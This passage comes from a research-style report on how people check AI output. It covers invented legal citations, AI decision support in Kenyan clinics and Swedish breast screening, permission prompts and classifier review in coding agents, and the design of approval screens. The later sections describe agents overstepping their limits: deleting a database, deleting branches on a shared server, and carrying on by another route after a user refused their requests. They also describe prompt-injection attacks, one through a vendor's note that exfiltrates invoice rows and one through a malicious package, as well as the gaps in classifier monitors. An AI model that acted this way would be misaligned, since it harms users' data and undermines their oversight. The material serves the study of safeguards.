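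Output from specialist legal software also needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Current products may do better, but Vaquill found that 30 to 40 of the 117 US lawyer entries that name a tool involve one sold to lawyers. A rule against using ChatGPT for research would therefore miss a substantial share of known cases.

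### Have sanctions and certification rules reduced the problem?

The evidence does not show that sanctions have reduced invented citations. The fine in *Mata* was widely publicized, but by Vaquill's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. This doesn't show that sanctions are useless, because more lawyers were using AI, and courts and opponents were learning what to look for. The number might have risen faster without the fines.

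The worldwide figures have fallen recently. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools, according to Robert. Charlotin has developed a citation checker, so he has some stake in that explanation, but it is plausible.

Part of the fall is probably due to a delay in finding cases. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, and decisions were spread evenly over the second quarter, only about 700 of those cases were decided in that period. The other 175 or so would be older decisions that Charlotin added late, and the counts for the most recent quarters are likely to rise in the same way. A shift towards subtler errors would also lower the count, because fewer people would notice them.

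The decline isn't visible everywhere. A British tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). None of these figures compares similar courts with and without a particular rule, as a test of the rules would require.

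Sanctions probably encourage lawyers to be honest after invented citations are discovered more than they encourage them to check citations before filing. Several courts have said they would or might have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been candid. Among US lawyer entries with a dollar figure, the median is $3,000, which is small compared with the cost of careful research on many briefs. Damage to a lawyer's reputation may matter more, though it also depends on getting caught.

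Under certification rules, the person filing must confirm that the citations are accurate. According to Ropes & Gray, one magistrate judge required a litigant to attach a sworn declaration to any future filing prepared with AI, naming the tool, marking the passages it had produced and confirming their accuracy. Marking the passages could help a reader by showing where to look. The confirmation adds less, because a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies under the federal courts' Rule 11 that its legal arguments have a proper basis after a reasonable inquiry. Two of the lawyers in *Lexos* signed filings without reading them, and they could have signed a second statement just as easily. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered but declined to adopt a general certification rule for AI, according to Vaquill.

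### Making the citation check hard to skip

A required check before filing is more promising if it leaves evidence that someone did it. An instruction to check is not enough, since the nurses Westbrook and colleagues observed had one and still almost never checked independently. A firm could ask for a list of citations with a link to each opinion, the passage that supports the argument and the name of the person who read it. The list would show whether a check was missing and who was responsible for it.

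The check also has to cover the final text. The *Lexos* drafter substantially expanded the brief after circulating the first version, so even a perfect check of that version would not have covered the additions. Filing software could compare the brief with the checked list and hold the brief back if a citation or quotation had changed. It would be less reliable at detecting changes to how the brief describes a case, so a person would have to review those edits.

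Suppose a brief cites 25 cases, and a lawyer needs one minute to look up each and 20 minutes to read the relevant parts. The lookups take 25 minutes and the reading more than eight hours. Lookups are therefore easy to justify for every filing, but full reading may use up much of the time the AI saved. Supplying the supporting passage with each citation would shorten the reading. However, a lawyer who sees one well-chosen paragraph of an opinion could be misled, as the doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues were, especially if the AI chose the paragraph.

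## Two medical workflows that changed how AI output reaches clinicians

The lawyers who filed invented cases and the doctors who sent faulty replies were supposed to check text that an AI had written. Two health services tested different arrangements on real patients. At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, clinicians make the decisions and an AI model checks them. The clinicians kept better records with the AI, but a randomised trial found no significant benefit to patients. In the Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI, AI software sorted scans by risk, and only the riskiest went to a second radiologist. The radiologists found more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings.

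### A visit with AI Consult

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and may see five or six patients an hour. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that runs inside the clinics' medical-record software.

The officer first types in the patient's main complaint. When the officer moves on to another field, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of local guidelines and examples of what warrants each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. The same thing happens after the officer enters clinical notes, test orders, a diagnosis and medicines.

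A green tick means the model found no concern. A yellow response appears as a bell, which the officer may open or ignore. A red response opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then keep the decision or change it, and the model checks any change. On average, the model responded seven or eight times per visit.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. The alert led Njeri to examine the patient again, whereas a drafted reply gives a doctor a finished answer to approve.

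Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. The advice has to arrive after the officer has formed a view but before anyone acts on that view.

Penda also had to adjust the alert thresholds. It made missing vital signs a reason for a red alert, because an officer can't choose tests or a diagnosis sensibly without them. Gaps in the patient's history triggered red alerts at first, but this produced so many alerts that Penda relaxed the rule. It added the green tick because officers who saw nothing on the screen kept waiting in case an alert was coming.

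In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 records from the months when the clinics used that version. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record. The officers had written their own notes before asking for feedback, so deciding first didn't reliably protect them from bad advice. Penda's audit of 100 cases had found no harmful advice. At a rate of 7.8% it should have found about eight cases, so the two reviews probably applied different standards.

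### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to officers with the tool and 18,990 to officers without it. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 records on a five-point scale. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

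In the main study period, which began on 1 March, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in about 49% of visits where the officer had the tool, compared with about 57% of visits without it.

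The ratings are fairly noisy. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). The raters also judged the record without seeing the patient. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, and a fuller record can make the same care look better. OpenAI funded the study, chose the panel and employed some of the researchers, and Penda employed others.

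Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

### What changed when Penda coached its staff

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last response on at least one part of the visit was red. It could calculate this for both groups because the model also checked the control group's records without showing anyone the results.

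At the start, officers left 35% to 40% of visits in red whether or not they could see the alerts, so a pop-up they had to acknowledge changed very little by itself. One reason was that the system slowed down when many officers used it at once, which delayed the alerts. Some officers also wrote up visits after the patient had gone to collect medicines. During this period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the officer saw the alerts.

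Penda made the software faster and coached officers to write their notes during the visit. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool. Managers also showed each officer their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers', and many officers were surprised. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 13% in the main period. Officers also gained experience with the tool over the same weeks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of coaching from practice or better software. The officers with the most unresolved alerts started to do worse again near the end.

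An officer could also clear a red alert by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's care. Korom and colleagues compared the final colour for each part of the visit with the doctors' ratings to see whether the colours meant anything.

| Final colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error | Error in choosing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
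| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about tests. Even when treatment had a green tick, the doctors found an error a third of the time. Treating a green tick as clearance would therefore be automation bias.

Officers with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts over time. The share of their visits in which the model's first response on any part was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the control group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. This suggests that officers learned from the feedback. But red alerts, which were meant for serious concerns, still appeared in at least a third of visits, and some officers complained of alert fatigue.

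### The randomised trial found no significant benefit to patients

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

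Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, and another contributed 401 control patients and 1,088 AI patients. Michigan Public reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had eight more failures.

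The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of its researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial may also understate the tool's effect because it came soon after the earlier study in the same clinics, so some officers in the control group had probably spent weeks learning from the alerts.

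The records improved again. An expert panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra three minutes in the earlier study may be temporary. The model itself cost four cents per patient.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their response was unjustified in 716. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The null result may therefore be partly due to officers not fully following good advice.

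Another possibility is that better records don't mean much better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026). Health workers wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A clinic doctor examined and treated the same patient, then compared the two versions without knowing which was which.

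The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the detection of malaria, urinary infections or anaemia. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

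These health workers had a different role from Penda's officers, often saw patients they would normally refer, and knew their plans would not affect treatment, so the study doesn't show that AI Consult fails. But it weakens the evidence from Penda's records, because expert ratings of notes improved in Nigeria too.

### How MASAI divided the radiologists' attention

Two radiologists normally read every scan in European breast screening. The MASAI trial compared this with AI-supported reading among 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

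The software, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The software also flagged about the riskiest 1% of scans as extra-high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall the women in this group for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The software marked suspicious areas on images with risk scores of 8 and above. Hernström and colleagues explain that these marks were hidden at first and radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of their reading. But radiologists could see the risk score from the start, so their first look was not independent of the AI.

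A trial of this kind needs to count the cancers that screening missed as well as those it found. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) used interval cancers to do this. These are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table combines both reports.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
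|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. It therefore shows that cutting readings by 44% did not greatly increase the interval-cancer rate, but it does not show that AI lowered it.

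The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, or 11 fewer, but screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. In its position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the type that would most clearly suggest overdiagnosis. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds should help determine whether finding the additional cancers was beneficial.

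### What could explain the difference between the trials

In both workflows, the clinician looks at the case before seeing the AI's specific findings. This order seems sensible because, in the research that Columbia DBMI describes, seeing an AI suggestion first made clinicians more likely to defer to it. But neither trial had a group that saw the AI's findings first, so neither shows how much the order matters.

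The source of the AI's information may matter more. Transpara analyses the scan, so it can detect a tumour that the radiologist overlooked. AI Consult receives only what the officer types, so it can't account for a symptom the officer never asked about, which is a form of correlated misses. In three of the 12 safety incidents during Penda's first study, the necessary detail never reached the record or the patient left before care was complete. In Nigeria, the model gave better feedback when it received the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's.

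MASAI also used the AI to counter people's tendency to miss rare targets. If only half of the 338 cancers found by screening were among the 3,800 scans with a score of 10, about 1 in 22 of those scans would contain a cancer, compared with 1 in 157 overall. Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to know which scans were risky, so that they would look harder at those and raise fewer false alarms on the rest. The researchers call this a "beneficial bias".

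The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with extra-high-risk scans, despite the instruction to recall them by default. Recalling all 655 would have added about 400 recalls, raising the total by more than a third. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had over five years' experience, which probably helped them decide which flags to dismiss.

MASAI tested the scores, the marks, the recall instruction and the allocation of second readers together, so any of them could account for the additional cancers detected. Radiologists' practice with the software may also have contributed. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the software and trusted it more as they saw the results of their recalls.

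Other trials have combined radiologists and AI differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A scan with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the readings independent but saves no work, because both radiologists still read every scan. Hernström and colleagues cite studies from Sweden and Hungary in which one radiologist with AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists without it. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain might come from its different software or from showing radiologists the AI's information while they read.

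### Using these designs outside medicine

AI Consult's design suits work in which a person already makes the decision and more accuracy is worth some extra time. It would suit the online shop from the refund example less well. If an employee had to decide on each refund before seeing the AI's proposal, the shop would lose most of the labour savings it bought the AI for.

Allocating review by risk is more promising for the shop. Each month, 960 refunds pass the automated check, 10 of them wrong, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each takes 160 hours. If a risk score flagged 7.2% of them, or 69, the employee could spend ten minutes on each of those and one minute on each of the other 891, for a total of about 26 hours. If 8 of the 10 wrong refunds were among the 69, the employee would find an error in up to 1 in 9 of those cases, often enough to stay alert.

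The saving depends on the score being good, and MASAI had unusually reliable ways to test this. Laboratory analysis of tissue confirmed each cancer, and a regional cancer registry and two years of follow-up helped reveal cancers that screening had missed. The shop has nothing similar, because overpaid customers seldom complain. Randomly sampling low-risk refunds would be slow, since at a rate of 2 errors in 891, a thorough review of 50 a month would find about one error every nine months. Before relying on the score, the shop could test it on fully investigated old refunds, together with some deliberately wrong ones. Planted errors may be easier to detect than real ones, so the test could still make the score look better than it is.

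A person should also look at cases with low scores. In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan, including those with a score of 1, so the trial provides no evidence that low-risk cases can safely skip human review. The other risk is that the employee lacks the knowledge to reject bad flags. The Swedish radiologists could dismiss most extra-high-risk warnings without an evident loss in overall accuracy, while the health workers in Kano could barely tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice. A new employee who has only approved AI-proposed refunds may be more like the Kano health workers, and would need practice on cases with known answers before a risk score could safely shorten their reviews.

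## Permission prompts in coding agents

The employee in the refund example approves about 960 refunds a month. A programmer using a coding agent can face that many approval decisions in a couple of weeks, since the AI company Anthropic puts the number at dozens or hundreds a day. Each one is a handoff from approval to action, because the command runs once the programmer agrees. Some commands cannot be undone.

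Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) presents data on how people respond to permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users approved nearly every command, and in a test most people also approved a dangerous one. The article also announced that a second AI model would take over most approvals by default.

### How an agent asks, and how people turn the questions off

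Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code without asking permission, then proposes a shell command, a line of text that the computer executes. Before the command runs, the software around the model checks it against the user's rules. A deny rule blocks the command, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule requires the user's approval. If no rule applies, the user gets an approval prompt, a request to allow the agent's next action. The user can refuse, approve once, or approve and stop being asked about that command. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the last choice is permanent for shell commands within the project folder.

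Some allow rules are much broader than they look. A rule for `npm test` allows only the command that runs the project's tests, but a rule for everything that starts with `python` allows any Python program, including one the agent has just written to delete files. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% had rules that allow any command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. Even if they cover only those with rules, about 24% of users had effectively stopped the prompts for most of what an agent might do.

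Claude Code also has settings that change what it asks about in general.

| Setting | What runs without a prompt | Main check on a dangerous command |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The user |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands in the project folder | The user, for other commands |
| Auto | Whatever the second model allows | The second model |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | Deny rules and a few built-in prompts |

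Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments, where the agent can't damage the host computer. In the August data, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, with no one approving commands. Some of those sessions presumably ran in isolation, so the figure doesn't measure how often people used the mode recklessly.

Users of other agents do the same. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without prompts.

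### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts for permission to run commands. Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve those, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. OpenAI has a model that can answer permission requests in the user's place, and it approved 99.1% of them in a sample of the company's own work.

Surveys give better reasons for concern. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about prompts, 48% said they read the prompts carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

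Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so a careful code review later may not reveal it.

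Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve permission prompts without a close look than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavier users might both hear more about such problems and check prompts less closely.

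Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. If a tired user approved fifty prompts, software that learned from those clicks would treat them as standing permission, even though they came from fatigue.

### The test with 1,053 people

Measuring what people miss requires planting a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

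The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the commands to its classifier, the model that reviews actions in auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, and a working programmer who sees dozens or hundreds of prompts a day could reach 50 in a morning. But the testers who got that far may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the decline unless the planted command's position was random.

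People can do better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the seven. Some of the seven were trivial. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was not a serious lapse in vigilance. The prompts were few and in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal, but the studies differ in too many ways to show which condition made the difference.

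### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed 6 that people refused. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If commands have to get past both the classifier and the person, the two stop 943 of them, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stops 89.0%, so the person adds 0.6 percentage points and must answer every prompt to do so.

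People's misses are also correlated with the classifier's, as in the refund example. People caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If the two had erred independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance if every tester saw a different command. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one obscure command could account for much of the overlap.

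The person adds so little mainly because the testers caught so few dangerous commands of any kind. Correlation matters less, since even with fully independent errors the two would have stopped only 953 commands, or 90.5%. A reviewer who caught 60% of the 116 would have stopped about 70 of them and brought the total to almost 96%.

### Why the classifier misses some commands

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and any action it flags goes through a slower second pass that uses reasoning.

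The second pass is meant to reduce false alarms, which are harmless actions that a check rejects. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it also raised the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

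In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite work that other people rely on. Human review ought to help most in these cases, because the person who gave the instruction knows what they meant by it. The testers had little chance to show this benefit because the projects weren't theirs.

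### How much the comparison proves

Anthropic tested its own product and reported the results in an article that announced it as the new default. The article doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge whether those commands happened to suit the classifier's rules.

The testers also had little at stake. Several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees reasonably pay less attention when an agent runs in a controlled environment, and a test environment is highly controlled. A programmer whose own database is at risk might check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and they had no release deadline. The 13.6% is therefore a rough guide to the share of dangerous commands that programmers catch at work. Even if working programmers caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still catch less than half as many as the classifier.

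Auto mode could also do harm by encouraging people to use agents more. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, though this doesn't mean it does nine times as much work overall. People missed 910 commands and the classifier missed 116, so at those rates agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode let more through than people did. The calculation is different for users who read each prompt, and Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them.

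Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Such harm appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode. If the safety systems had flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto ones, 24 harmful sessions in each group would have produced the same percentages. A model that grades harm may also overlook some of the same things as a model that screens for it.

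Outside tests of the classifier have had mixed results. Two companies working with Anthropic found that auto mode stopped most or all of their attacks. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above Anthropic's figure. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that a classifier is better than constant prompts, but notes that this one let through 11% of dangerous commands and would like more independent confirmation.

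### Interrupting instead of approving

People who stop approving each step may still be supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that experienced users approve less and interrupt more. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, The Decoder reports, while interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. On this view, clicking through prompts is partly a sign that people have switched to a better way of keeping control.

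The surveys partly support this. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, and 69% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some of the change comes from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

Interruption works best against errors that take a while to develop. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky command. A wrong approach unfolds over minutes and the programmer can usually discard the result, whereas the agent at PocketOS deleted the database in seconds.

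Interrupting an agent also depends on someone noticing the problem. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but consequential errors when they reviewed an agent's steps in the usual detailed list. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Salerno and colleagues found that 40% of their respondents at least sometimes let agents run with little active monitoring. Interruption is therefore a reasonable way to steer an agent only if something else holds back irreversible actions.

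### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also research a task and write a plan before it edits anything. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual commands.

Users can judge a plan against what they want because it describes the work in terms of the goal, which they know better than anyone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, and that a raw one-line command gives them the least. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever is in that file.

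Rejecting a plan also takes little effort and is often useful. The user picks "No, keep planning" and tells the agent what to change, so many of the 39% are probably requests for a different approach rather than discoveries of an error. Plans also come up less often than commands, and at a natural pause. Many people who see a plan asked for it, so they already intended to read it. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't show how many bad plans people approve, because nobody planted bad plans to test this.

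Approving a plan doesn't determine which commands the agent will run. The first option on Claude Code's approval screen accepts the plan and starts auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. A user may approve a plan to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code) while thinking only of the copies on their own computer. In an incident at Anthropic that began with a similar request, the agent deleted branches on the shared server. The classifier or the user still has to catch such a command before it runs.

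### What still needs a person

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. By its own numbers, someone who has already answered fifty prompts would catch about one dangerous command in twenty, so this review has to be kept apart from routine prompts. In Claude Code, a user can write ask rules for a few named actions, such as deploying to production, and leave the rest to the classifier, which keeps questions rare enough to take seriously. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration from OpenAI's internal use, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval under the old arrangement. The reviewing model refused 7 of them, the agent found a safer route in 4 cases, and 3 questions reached the user.

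Asking people fewer questions doesn't guarantee better answers. In a second group of Yan's participants, a model handled the harmless-looking actions and asked people about only ten, including all seven that overreached. They approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, but 81% of their rules were "ask", so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The content and timing of prompts probably matter as much as their number.

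A deny rule is safer than a prompt or an instruction for actions that nobody should approve. In auto mode, the classifier blocks an action if the user has typed something like "don't push", but Anthropic warns that compaction can remove that message. Summer Yue believes this happened to an instruction she gave OpenClaw. A deny rule stays in force after compaction.

Blocking one command may not prevent what the user was worried about. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on in some other way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals.

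Willison would rather limit what an agent can reach. He describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests. The command looks ordinary, so neither a programmer nor a classifier would have much reason to stop it, but the program it downloads sends all the data it can find to an attacker. If the agent has no access to customer records, the program can't steal them, even if both the programmer and the classifier approve the command.

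## What an approval screen should show, and when it should appear

An approval prompt usually describes only the agent's next action, but whatever makes that action wrong may have happened several steps earlier, so a reviewer can read the prompt carefully and still not have the information needed to catch the problem. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 problem reports involved prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. Researchers have recently tested what a prompt should contain and how often an agent should stop to ask for approval.

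### How a permitted email can break the user's rule

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and email an outside auditor "summary totals only". An attacker has planted instructions in a vendor's note, and they lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user allowed email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's rule.

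Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because it only becomes visible when someone connects the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. Displaying the recipient's name in large type would help people catch local violations, but not the problem with report.csv.

A full log of the agent's actions would contain the missing fact, but the reviewer would have to find the relevant lines and work out how they fit together. Hossain and colleagues designed a screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that shows the reviewer how the actions fit together. It follows four principles.

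| Principle | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Restate the user's intent | The screen quotes "summary totals only" at the top, exactly as the user wrote it |
| Show the exact action | It lists the tool, file and recipient from the software's own record; if these change after the review, the software checks again |
| State the combined consequence | One statement explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor |
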